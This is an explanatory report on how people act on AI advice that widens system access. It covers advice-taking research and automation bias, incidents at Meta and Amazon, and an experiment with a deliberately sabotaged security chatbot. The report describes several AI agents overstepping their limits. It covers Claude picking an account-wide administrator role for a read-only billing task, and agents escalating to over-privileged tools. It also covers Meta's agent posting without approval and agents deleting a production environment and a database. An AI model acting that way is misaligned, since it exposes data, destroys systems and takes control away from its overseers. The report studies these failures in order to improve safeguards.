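# When People Act on AI Advice That Widens System Permissions

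## Access changes, advice and how following it is measured

Running computer systems involves constant decisions about who and what may use them. An engineer opens a network port so that two programs can exchange data, an administrator gives a new colleague access to a database, and a home user lets an app read a folder of photographs. People used to turn to manuals, colleagues and internet forums for help with these decisions. Now they also turn to AI chatbots and to AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and operating other software. Some of these tools' proposals give a person or program more access than the work requires, and people accept some of them. Psychologists have studied advice-taking for decades and security researchers have studied access mistakes, mostly separately and with different measures.

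### Permissions, roles and least privilege

A permission is a rule that lets a person or program read, change, run or administer something, such as a file, a billing account or a whole cloud service. A large organisation has too many permissions to assign one at a time, so administrators bundle them into roles and assign the roles. A role for viewing bills might contain only permission to see invoices. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) defines the administrator role as having every privilege on a system. An access change is any change to who or what holds a permission, or to a setting that guards access, such as a firewall port or a screen lock. The usual standard for judging an access change is least privilege, which means that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs.

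In a case inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, Claude fell short of that standard. Asked to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a cloud role that grants full administrative control over the entire account. A separate classifier that automatically reviews the agent's actions before they run caught the mismatch and blocked the change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both a read-only role and the administrator role would presumably have let someone read the invoices, but the administrator role would also have let them delete databases or create new accounts. An agent overreaches when its action goes beyond its task in this way. No person acted on Claude's choice, so the case is not evidence of how people respond, but it shows the kind of proposal they may face.

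*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) formally defines over-privileged tool choices, roughly as follows. Let U be the set of tools that would do the job and the agent has not yet ruled out, and let p(t) be the privilege level of tool t. Choosing tool h is over-privileged if U contains any tool t with p(t) < p(h). The definition covers an agent that starts with the powerful tool, and also one that switches to it after a weaker tool fails for a temporary reason unrelated to privilege. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a test of eight models on 544 such scenarios. Stating each tool's privilege in its description cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved them in that case, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help. On most models, though, the privilege information mainly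 delayed escalation until the agent had tried the standard tools. People working with agents can therefore expect an over-broad proposal now and then, even when no attacker is involved.

Ordinary cloud software is also often granted more permissions than it needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) measured excess permissions in serverless applications, which consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. Of the applications studied, 18.8% had unneeded permissions that allowed privilege escalation, which means gaining further permissions. The overprivilege ratio, the study's measure of excess, was 3.60 when each function had its own policy and 95.94 when one policy covered them all. A fair assessment of an AI's access advice would therefore compare it with existing practice, which is often poor.

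### Carrying out advice, approving a request, setting a rule

People can accept an AI's proposal about access in three different ways, and findings about one do not automatically carry over to the others.

When a person carries out the advice, the AI tool may have no access to the system. It writes a few lines of instructions, and an engineer pastes them into a terminal or follows them on the cloud provider's website. The engineer needs the authority to make the change, has to find the right screen, and will usually come across some information about what is changing.

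Approving an agent's request takes much less effort because the agent has already prepared the action. The person only has to answer a permission prompt, a message asking them to allow or deny that one action, and can approve it with one keystroke.

A standing rule lets a person approve requests without even a keystroke. The person decides in advance whether to allow, be asked about or never allow a kind of action, and the decision covers requests nobody has seen yet. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can create such a rule by clicking "don't ask again" or by writing an allow-rule into a settings file. People can easily misjudge how much a rule permits. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" permits nearly anything on the machine, even though it looks narrow, because a Python program can do nearly anything there. Anthropic describes rules of this sort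 as essentially equivalent to allowing any command.

How much a person would have seen of the billing request depends on how it was handled. An engineer following a chatbot's instructions would have attached the administrator role by hand, with its name on the screen. An engineer answering a prompt would have seen a line of code with the role's name somewhere in it. If a standing rule had allowed the cloud provider's command-line tool and there was no automatic check, nobody would have seen anything.

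### Why an over-broad grant may be easy to accept

The way access control works gives a reason to suspect that people accept advice to grant too much access more readily than other kinds of bad advice, but this is not an experimental finding.

Suppose an engineer's program needs to read one folder in the company's storage. If an AI tool suggests a permission that is too narrow, the program fails at once with an error, and the engineer asks again. If the permission is too broad, the program runs just as it would with the exact one, so the engineer sees no difference. The difference appears later, if at all, when an attacker takes over the program or a bug makes it delete files outside its folder. Much of the harm then falls on other people, such as customers or the security team. Anyone who judges advice by whether the error message went away will count over-broad advice as good, and will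 probably trust its source more the next time.

Research on administrators working without AI supports parts of this argument. Shen, Shan and Zhou observe in *Multiview* that users tell administrators when the system denies their requests but rarely notice or complain about excess permissions. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, they add that an over-granted permission can go unnoticed for months until someone exploits it. They also cite a study of online forums and mailing lists in which 38.1% of fixes for access-denied problems granted too much. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) attributes many such mistakes to trial and error, in which administrators who lack a precise error message try one setting after another to get around the denial. Bad advice also contributes. For one problem with the Apache web server,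 the most upvoted forum answer was to switch off Apache's access control completely, which would have fixed the error.

In laboratory experiments, however, lack of information seems to have caused more over-granting than indifference did. Shen, Shan and Zhou gave 32 administrators six real access-denied problems. The administrators introduced 27 over-grants when they had the software's original log messages, but only one when the messages included the missing details of the denial. In the *Multiview* experiment, with 20 participants and five problems, the share of insecure fixes fell from 44.0% to 2.0% when a tool listed the possible fixes and the effect of each on the rest of the system. The participants in these experiments had strong incentives to grant broad access, but mostly stopped doing so once they could see a narrower fix.

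By this argument, AI advice could help if the chatbot names the exact missing permission, as a better log message would, or make matters worse if it repeats the popular forum answer. An organisation can also change the incentives by making an over-broad grant cause an error as noticeable as the one from a grant that is too narrow, as the automatic check in the billing case did.

### Judge-advisor experiments and weight on advice

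To find out how much people follow advice, psychologists mostly use the judge-advisor experiment. A participant gives an answer, sees some advice, and then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, the standard measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose an administrator thinks a contractor's temporary access should last 10 days. An AI tool recommends 30, and the administrator settles on 15. The weight on advice is (15 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.25, meaning the administrator moved a quarter of the way toward the recommendation. A value of 0 means the person did not move, and 1 means they fully adopted the advice. Values outside that range also occur. An administrator who reacts against the advice and settles on 8 days scores −0.1. When the advice is close to the first answer, small changes can produce extreme values.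 Someone who starts at 29 days, is advised 30 and ends at 27 scores −2 for a change of two days.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) used this method with 69 participants in a university course, who played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The average weight on advice was 0.38 when the advice was labelled "enterprise AI", 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. On average, then, participants moved somewhat less than halfway from their own forecast towards the advice. The differences between labels were not statistically significant, and each label came with a different forecasting task in a fixed order, so the study is not a clean test of the source's effect.

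Even that result depends on how the weight is calculated. When Liu and Sinchaisri fitted a single weight to all the rounds for each source, the weights rose to 0.65 for enterprise AI and 0.55 for each of the others. This method counts a round more heavily the further the advice was from the participant's first answer, so participants must have moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when the disagreement was large. The same pattern would be worrying for access advice, because the proposals furthest from what a person had in mind include the worst ones. But these were forecasts by students, which are far removed from decisions about firewall settings.

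An average of 0.4 can also describe two quite different groups of people. Everyone might move 40% of the way towards the advice, or four people in ten might adopt it fully while the other six ignore it. Access decisions usually allow only the second pattern, because a port, for example, is either open or closed.

### Measures for yes-or-no decisions

"Deny" is coded as 0 and "allow" as 1. If a person first answers deny and the AI advises allow, the formula's denominator is 1, so the result is 0 if the person keeps their answer and 1 if they switch. If the person already agrees with the AI, the denominator is 0 and the formula gives no value. Averaged over many decisions, weight on advice is therefore the share of disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

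That share has its own name, the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets it beside a cruder measure, the agreement fraction:

- switch fraction = decisions switched to match the AI / decisions with initial disagreement
- agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI / all decisions

The agreement fraction and the switch fraction can differ widely. Suppose an administrator and an AI tool agree from the start on 80 of 100 access requests, and the administrator switches to the tool's answer on 5 of the other 20. The agreement fraction is 85% and the switch fraction is 25%, but only the switch fraction reflects the influence of the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's. Measuring this in an experiment requires recording each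 person's answer before they see the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a profile and rated their confidence. They then read an AI's prediction and its explanation, and had to identify the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it, before answering again.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that neither fraction shows whether the advice was correct. The remedy is to split the disagreements by whether the person or the AI was right. This gives two measures: the share of correct advice that people adopt after a wrong first answer, and the share of wrong advice that they reject after a right one.

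In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculated both measures across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on questions such as skin cancer, faked videos and the likelihood of rearrest. When the AI disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80%. Weighting the two switch rates, 34% and 20%, by how often each situation arose gives an overall switch fraction of roughly 29%. That figure alone doesn't show that people rejected most of the correct advice as well as most of the wrong advice.

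This evidence suggests that people are, if anything, too resistant to AI advice, but there are reasons to doubt that this holds for access changes. Participants in these experiments committed to an answer before they received the advice, whereas an engineer who asks a chatbot how to fix a permission error often has no answer to defend. The participants were also rarely specialists. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation.

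### Automation bias

Researchers who study cockpits and control rooms worry that people follow machines too easily. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. It leads to commission errors, where people do something wrong because the aid advised it, such as attaching an administrator role on an AI's suggestion. It also leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid did not point it out, such as an open port that an AI security review failed to mention.

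In the classic experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulator. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight flights. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do, while the rest had only the instruments.

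The aid was good but failed on twelve events. On six it gave no instruction, and on the other six it gave one that contradicted the gauges or the map. The experimenters had told the students that the aid might fail and that the instruments, which were on the same screen, were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). This is a strong result because both groups faced the same events and only the aid differed. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none, and 23.1% followed all six. Students without the aid received no wrong instructions, so the 65% has no comparison group and is not a measured effect of the aid. The rate is still striking, because the students estimated the aid's accuracy at about 82% on average,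 below the true 94%, and knew that the gauges contradicting it were perfectly accurate. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

The aided group still did better overall. On the 88 events that the aid called correctly, the aided group got about 83 right and the unaided group 72. That gain of 11 outweighed the loss of about six events when the aid failed. Out of all 100 events, the aided group scored 88.67 and the unaided group 83.68. The abstract of the published paper says the unaided group outperformed the aided one, which fits the events the aid got wrong but not these totals. Relying on a mostly reliable aid was therefore reasonable in the simulator, where every event counted equally. Access changes do not count equally, since fixing eleven permission errors quickly does little to make up for giving one stranger administrative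 control of the account.

Professionals did not do noticeably better than the students who pressed buttons for course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other fire indicators. The same pilots answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In an earlier simulator study of an engine fire, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine on its faulty advice, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this literature, found that complacency, a related problem, affected both novices and experts and that simple practice did not cure it.

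Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it and defers to the machine anyway. An engineer who follows a bad instruction to attach a role without opening its list of permissions shows the weak form. One who reads "full administrative control", thinks it odd, and goes ahead because they assume the AI knows best shows the strong form. A clearer display should help the first engineer but may do little for the second. The simulator's error counts are consistent with either form.

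Jovchevski and colleagues also restrict the term "automation bias" to cases where contrary evidence was available, and they exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. By that standard, a person who approves a cryptic command with no way to find out what it does has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. The distinction affects whether the user or the designer of the prompt should fix the problem.

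### Approval rate and miss rate

Permission prompts do not fit neatly into any of these experimental designs. People give no initial answer, so researchers cannot count how often they change it. Companies tend to report the approval rate instead, which is the share of all requests, safe and harmful, that people allow. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and should be approved.

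If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses only those 10 and has an approval rate of 99%. An inattentive reviewer who allows everything has an approval rate of 100%, only one percentage point higher. The miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests that people allow, is 0% for the perfect reviewer and 100% for the inattentive one.

| Reviewer | Safe requests allowed (of 990) | Harmful requests allowed (of 10) | Approval rate | Miss rate |
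|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 990 | 0 | 99% | 0% |
| Inattentive | 990 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Overcautious, but catches all harm | 970 | 0 | 97% | 0% |
| Refuses only the wrong requests | 960 | 10 | 97% | 100% |

In general, if h is the harmful share of requests, r the share of safe requests that people refuse and m the miss rate, then

approval rate = (1 − h)(1 − r) + h × m

When h is 1%, increasing the miss rate from 0% to 100% raises the approval rate by only one percentage point. People's ordinary rejections of safe requests can easily have a larger effect. The bottom two rows of the table use 97%, the approval rate Anthropic reports for Claude Code. In this example, that rate is consistent with people catching every harmful request or none of them.

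The same difficulty affects claims about habituation, the fall in attention to a message that keeps appearing. If people approve more prompts in their second hour with an agent than in their first, they may have stopped reading, or the agent may have moved on to safer work. A rising miss rate on harmful requests of similar difficulty is much better evidence, and Anthropic found that testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. Collecting such evidence from everyday use is slow. If one request in a hundred is harmful, 1,000 prompts give researchers about ten chances to observe a miss, and they must first identify the harmful requests. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting harmful requests, but the people they observe then know they are in a study.

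## Meta and Amazon: engineers who followed an AI tool's advice

In three incidents at Meta and Amazon between December 2025 and March 2026, engineers relied on AI tools in their ordinary work and something went wrong. These cases avoid the artificiality of an experiment because nobody had planted a harmful request and the engineers did not know that outsiders would study their choices. But most of the evidence comes from leaked documents, unnamed employees and company statements responding to unwelcome press coverage. The Meta case comes closest to a person widening access on an AI's advice.

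### What happened at Meta

In March 2026 a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer gave the question to an in-house AI agent to analyse. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which broke the story from internal messages and an incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) explains that the agent should have shown the answer only to the engineer. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta employees without authorisation could see company and user data. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its severity scale.

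Nobody has published the question, the answer or the change that the asker made. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* describes a domino effect, and adds that Meta's internal report mentioned further, unspecified issues that contributed to the breach. Access did widen after a person acted on an AI's advice, but it is unclear whether the asker could have foreseen that. The advice may have told the asker to alter a permission, for example by opening a database to all staff, and the asker would then have accepted an over-broad grant. Access may instead have opened as a side effect of another change, such as one to an obscure setting that turned out to control access, and then a warning about broad permissions might never have come to mind.

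The known harm is small, which Engadget suspects was due to luck. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that "no user data was mishandled", and a source quoted in Engadget's account knew of no evidence that anyone had used the access or made the data public.

Most press coverage called the agent "rogue", which fits its posting but not what followed. The agent overreached by publishing an analysis that the engineer had only asked it to produce. The person who had asked the question on the forum then chose to follow the advice without checking it enough. The engineer could have tested or discarded the answer if the agent had kept it private, and even after it was posted, no data would have leaked if the asker had checked it and found that it was wrong.

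The two failures need different remedies. A permission prompt before posting would have let the engineer stop the answer, but a busy engineer could easily have approved publication without testing the advice. The Verge points out that nobody knows whether the engineer meant to post the answer anyway. If the engineer did, the agent's overreach made little difference to the outcome.

Restricting the agent's own access would not have stopped the asker either, because the agent changed nothing on Meta's systems except the forum thread. The asker followed its advice using their own permissions. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. Many companies try to control AI agents by limiting what the agents can access, but those limits don't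 stop employees from acting on an agent's advice.

### Whether the asker knew that a bot had answered

The published accounts give different impressions of whether the asker knew that an AI had written the answer. In The Information's account, the answer appeared on an employee help forum after a colleague had taken up the question, so the asker may have mistaken it for the colleague's own work. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) instead traces the exposure to a routine query put directly to the agent, in which case the asker would almost certainly have known that a machine was answering.

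The employee who asked the question very probably knew that the answer came from a bot. Clayton told The Verge that "the employee interacting with the system" was fully aware of dealing with a bot, citing a disclaimer in the post's footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. The quoted phrase could refer to the engineer who ran the agent, whose awareness nobody doubts. But the reply in the thread points to the asker, and Clayton went straight on to discuss the engineer who had acted on the advice. Meta has an interest in this account, since it moves the blame from the tool to the employee, and the thread is not public. However, the claim is specific, and any Meta employee who had seen the thread could have contradicted it to a reporter.

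If Meta is right, the asker understood from a label that an AI wrote the answer and followed its advice anyway. Such a label is not enough by itself. The case cannot show that these labels are useless, because when a label makes someone stop and check, there is no incident for the press to report. Controlled experiments on source labels are a better way to measure their effect.

The footer identified the author of the answer but, as far as Meta has described it, did not indicate whether anyone had checked it. The asker could have known that a bot wrote the post and still assumed that the colleague had read it before it went up. That assumption would have been reasonable on a staff forum, but it was false, and a label such as "no person has reviewed this answer" would have corrected it.

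### Meta's reply that a human could have given the same advice

Clayton also argued, correctly, that the agent had only posted inaccurate advice, which a human could have done too. The study that Shen, Shan and Zhou cite found that people on forums often recommend granting too much access. A fair comparison would be between the agent's answer and what colleagues usually post, but nobody outside Meta has the data to make it.

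The Verge replied that a human might have tested more and used better judgement before sharing the answer. The engineer in this case could have done both until the agent posted first. A colleague who answers under their own name also has a reputation to protect, and can say whether they have tried the advice themselves. An agent can answer every question on a forum in the time a colleague takes to answer one, so even if the two were wrong equally often, the agent could post far more bad advice.

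Meta's argument also reflects badly on the company. If a mistaken colleague could have caused the same exposure, then one employee's unchecked change was enough to open sensitive data, whoever had suggested it. Clayton said the incident would not have happened if the asker had known better or made other checks. If such checks were available, the asker's mistake fits the definition of automation bias. But the additional issues in Meta's internal report suggest that the asker's decision was only part of the cause, and a company can't rely on every engineer to know better every time.

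### Amazon's outdated wiki

An engineer followed an AI tool's bad advice in the outage that Amazon reviewed in March 2026, but nobody has reported that this involved a change to access. Excessive access was the problem in Amazon's December 2025 outage, though there are no reports that an AI tool recommended granting it.

NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, says Amazon's shopping site showed wrong delivery times at checkout on 2 March, with about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The documents named Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, as one of the triggers. Another outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders, after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the outage locked shoppers out of checkout, account details and prices for six hours,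 and was one of four serious incidents in a single week.

The Financial Times reported that a document prepared for Amazon's weekly operations meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting. The newspaper had seen both versions.

Amazon published a rebuttal on 11 March. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon did not date the incident, but it was probably the 2 March outage, since that is the one the internal documents connected with Q.

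In the same post, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting one team's error spread so far. This is hard to reconcile with its description of the events, in which a person made a mistake by following an AI tool's advice. Skitka and colleagues observed this kind of mistake, called a commission error, in their flight simulator experiment. Amazon could fairly reply that the wiki was wrong before any AI tool used it, and that an engineer who found the page without AI might have made the same mistake.

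Still, the tool may have made the mistake easier. Someone who opens an old wiki page can often tell that it is old from the date of the last edit, references to software the team no longer uses, or a listed contact who has left the company. An AI tool can turn the same page into a fluent answer without any of these signs. Amazon has not disclosed whether its tool showed the engineer the source. A link to the page with the date of its last edit would have been a simple safeguard.

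Corey Quinn, a cloud-cost consultant and regular critic of Amazon, thought the rebuttal was a poor defence. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) restates it as an admission that the tool read stale documents, the engineer trusted the result, and nothing stopped one person's mistake from spreading. Amazon agrees with him on the last point.

### The Kiro outage

The December 2025 outage happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, and involved Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon also sells to customers. The Financial Times based its account on four people familiar with the matter. As GeekWire summarises it, engineers allowed Kiro to make changes to a system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The system was down for 13 hours. Landymore, in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, adds from the same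 reporting that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions, and that the engineers made the change without the usually required approval from a second person.

Amazon responded on its website in February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the outage as very limited, affecting only a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It also said it had received no customer inquiries. Quinn notes that the region was AWS's separate mainland China operation, so the tool was down for all of it. The Financial Times had also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this second outage affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

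Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree more about blame than about events. Amazon said in its fuller statement, reported in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper's sources said that Kiro worked with its operator's permissions. If both are right, Kiro also had the engineer's excess permissions, and least privilege was violated before the agent did anything. Amazon has not explained who set up the engineer's role, or why.

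Engineers sometimes hold broad permissions for years without harm because they avoid actions they know would be reckless. An agent working under the same role has the same permissions but lacks the engineer's restraint. The engineer may never have considered deleting the environment, so the excess permissions may not have mattered until Kiro proposed the deletion.

The public record also doesn't show what the engineer approved. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Someone may have approved the deletion at a permission prompt, or a standing rule may have allowed it without one. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention, which makes the standing rule somewhat more likely. Which of these happened affects what the case is evidence of, because a person who reads and approves a request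 to delete a live system has failed in a different way from a person who never sees the request.

### Requiring a second person's approval

After the Kiro outage, Amazon listed "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use, among its new safeguards. This does not contradict the report that nobody else approved the change, and it suggests that the engineer's role had made a second approval unnecessary in practice.

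The dispute over the March outages was also about approval rules. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times account that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes. In its rebuttal, Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. A spokesperson repeated the denial in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

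Amazon did tighten its rules in some form. The internal documents in NDTV's report set out a 90-day reset for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Two people had to review an engineer's work before any coding change, and engineers had to use an internal documentation and approval tool as well as automated reliability checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". These rules covered every coding change to those systems, not only changes made with AI, so Amazon's denial and the leaked documents can both be accurate. However, they cannot both be consistent with the senior sign-off rule as the Financial Times described it, and no public document resolves that conflict.

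Requiring review based on a system's importance guards against bad advice better than requiring it based on AI use. In the wiki case, there was no AI-written code to flag. The engineer read some advice and acted on it, and a reviewer would have learned of the AI tool's part only if the engineer had mentioned it. At Meta, the change made by the employee who asked the question would have looked like any other employee's change. A rule triggered by AI-generated code would have missed both cases, but one based on the system's importance would at least have required a second person to check the change.

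It is less certain that the second person would have noticed anything. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of mistake 30% of the time. Two reviewers who judge independently will both miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they consult the same outdated wiki, or ask the same AI tool whether the change is safe, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and both may miss them as much as 30% of the time. A second approval therefore helps most when the reviewer has a different source of information, such as a list of everyone who will gain access.

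Reviewers also get tired. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, told The Register that people asked to approve agents' actions again and again will do a good job, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports the interview and notes that Amazon has a commercial reason to make this claim, because customers who must review every step will run fewer agents. Brandwine compared the problem to hospital alarms but gave no measurements. He was also talking about approvals in rapid succession, and reviewers can stay careful when important changes come up rarely. Amazon's reset requires two reviewers for every coding change on 335 systems, so it may be closer to rapid approval. Quinn adds that peer review depends on experienced staff, and Amazon had been laying them off by the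 thousands.

A review rule also has to be hard to skip. Amazon already had an approval process on 5 March, but the change that lost it 6.3 million orders was deployed without going through that process. Software that blocks unapproved changes would have been more reliable than a policy that relies on engineers to seek approval.

Brandwine would rather give each agent its own identity, with narrow permissions and a log of what it did and for whom. This addresses the Kiro problem, because the agent would not inherit an engineer's overly broad role. It would not have helped at Meta, where the agent only gave advice and the person who asked the question opened the data using their own permissions.

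### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

To learn how often people follow bad access advice, a researcher would need two counts:

share of bad advice followed = bad advice that people followed / bad advice that people received

Incident reports include a few cases in which engineers followed bad access advice, but they don't show how often engineers received such advice. If a company has three known incidents in a year and its engineers received ten pieces of bad advice, they followed at least 30% of them. If they received 10,000, the known cases amount to 0.03%. An engineer who rejects a bad suggestion leaves no incident to report, so the company will usually not know which figure is closer.

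The numerator is also incomplete. The Meta and Amazon cases became public because they were serious enough for internal reports and somebody talked to journalists. Over-broad permissions that nobody has exploited rarely come to light, whereas dramatic failures are easy to spot. *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, describes how an AI coding agent wiped PocketOS's production database during a routine task and caused an outage of more than 30 hours. The agent did the damage itself, so the case isn't evidence about people who follow advice, but nobody at PocketOS could have overlooked it. Public reports will tend to overrepresent cases like this one relative to unnoticed grants of excess access.

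Companies also decide how to describe the cause of an incident. Amazon labelled the Kiro outage user error, and somebody removed the reference to generative AI from the document on the March incidents. An analyst who counted AI-related incidents from Amazon's final documents would get a lower number than one who used the first draft.

Public databases repeat these problems and can add others. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that builds its entries from news coverage and uses AI to summarise and classify them. The AI-generated explanation in its entry *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* attributes the breach to AI systems "autonomously acting without authorization" and names the tool as "Meta's OpenClaw". Clayton had told The Verge that the tool resembled OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and that it took no action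 beyond answering a question. Anyone who used the entry to count cases of people following AI advice would probably leave out this incident, which is the clearest case.

In the statement that Landymore quotes, Amazon also said it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To test that, the company would have to compare error rates for similar changes made with and without AI help. Its logs could identify changes that agents made themselves, but when an engineer reads a chatbot's advice and types in the change by hand, the log records only the engineer's change. The comparison would therefore count the wiki incident as a mistake made without AI.

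## A security chatbot that gave bad advice: the Waterloo and Guelph experiment

Researchers who plant bad advice know exactly how much of it people received, which Meta and Amazon could not know. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment from the universities of Waterloo and Guelph in Canada. Fifteen people set up a Windows computer with the help of a chatbot that the researchers had altered to give bad advice on two of the five tasks. Participants followed the bad advice 16 of the 30 times they received it. Most of this advice weakened protection against unauthorised access, and participants applied it to a working computer, so the experiment comes close to showing that people change access to real systems on an AI's advice.

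### The five tasks

None of the participants was a cybersecurity professional, though four worked in software. The rest included a cashier, a nurse and several students. The researchers told them the study was about the usefulness of a new security chatbot. In the cover story, a company had hired each participant to work from home, sent them a laptop that hadn't been set up, and provided a chatbot trained to give security advice.

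Participants saw the task instructions, a chat window and the desktop of a Windows machine running on a server. They had no internet access, so the chatbot was their only source of information. After each task they rated how trustworthy the chatbot's instructions were, from 1 to 5. The advice was meant to be sound for the first three tasks and bad for the last two. The researchers varied the order of the tasks, so different people received bad advice on different subjects. No participants reported suspecting a deception.

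On the firewall task, the altered chatbot recommended opening ports 20 and 21 to incoming connections. File-transfer programs have traditionally used these ports, and the task description mentioned sending and receiving text files, so the advice seemed to fit. The chatbot also recommended setting the network to "private", which sounds cautious but makes Windows more open to other computers on the same network.

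On the screen lock task, the chatbot recommended turning the lock off or choosing the longest delay, which would let anyone who found the laptop unattended use it as its owner. For passwords, it suggested three or four characters, or the name of a familiar person or place. It also advised leaving the disk unencrypted, which meant a thief could read the files without the password. The disk was already unencrypted, so people who followed this advice failed to add a protection but did not remove one.

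The antivirus advice was to run several antivirus programs at once. This is a bad idea because the programs can interfere with one another, but it does not directly affect who can get into the computer.

### Sixteen tasks or twenty

Lit and colleagues report two inconsistent results. They write that participants completed 16 of the 30 bad-advice tasks as advised, but also that eight participants implemented all the bad advice and four implemented some of it. Each participant received two pieces of bad advice, so the second result would give 8 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 20 tasks completed as advised.

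Lit and colleagues do not explain the mismatch, but their descriptions of individual participants suggest that they swapped the eight and the four. Four people seem to have followed both pieces of bad advice and eight to have followed one, which gives 4 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 16. On either version, 12 of the 15 participants followed at least one piece of bad advice. The same descriptions give a count for each task:

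| Task | Bad advice | Received it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Open ports 20 and 21 | 7 | 6 |
| Password | Use a very short password or a familiar name | 5 | 4 |
| Antivirus | Run several programs at once | 6 | 3 |
| Encryption | Leave the disk unencrypted | 6 | 2 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off or set the longest delay | 6 | 1 |

Without the antivirus task, people followed 13 of the 24 pieces of advice that weakened access protection.

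The total of 16 is more certain than its split between tasks, because some cases call for judgement. One participant counted here as following the encryption advice left the disk unencrypted out of confusion and said he had not finished. Another made a password that described the experiment and included the year, but the paper does not give its length. The paper also contains small errors, such as a table of completed and uncompleted tasks that adds up to 76 when the 15 participants had 75 between them. Technical faults destroyed the recordings of what three participants did on the Windows machine, so their results depend on their own accounts and their chats.

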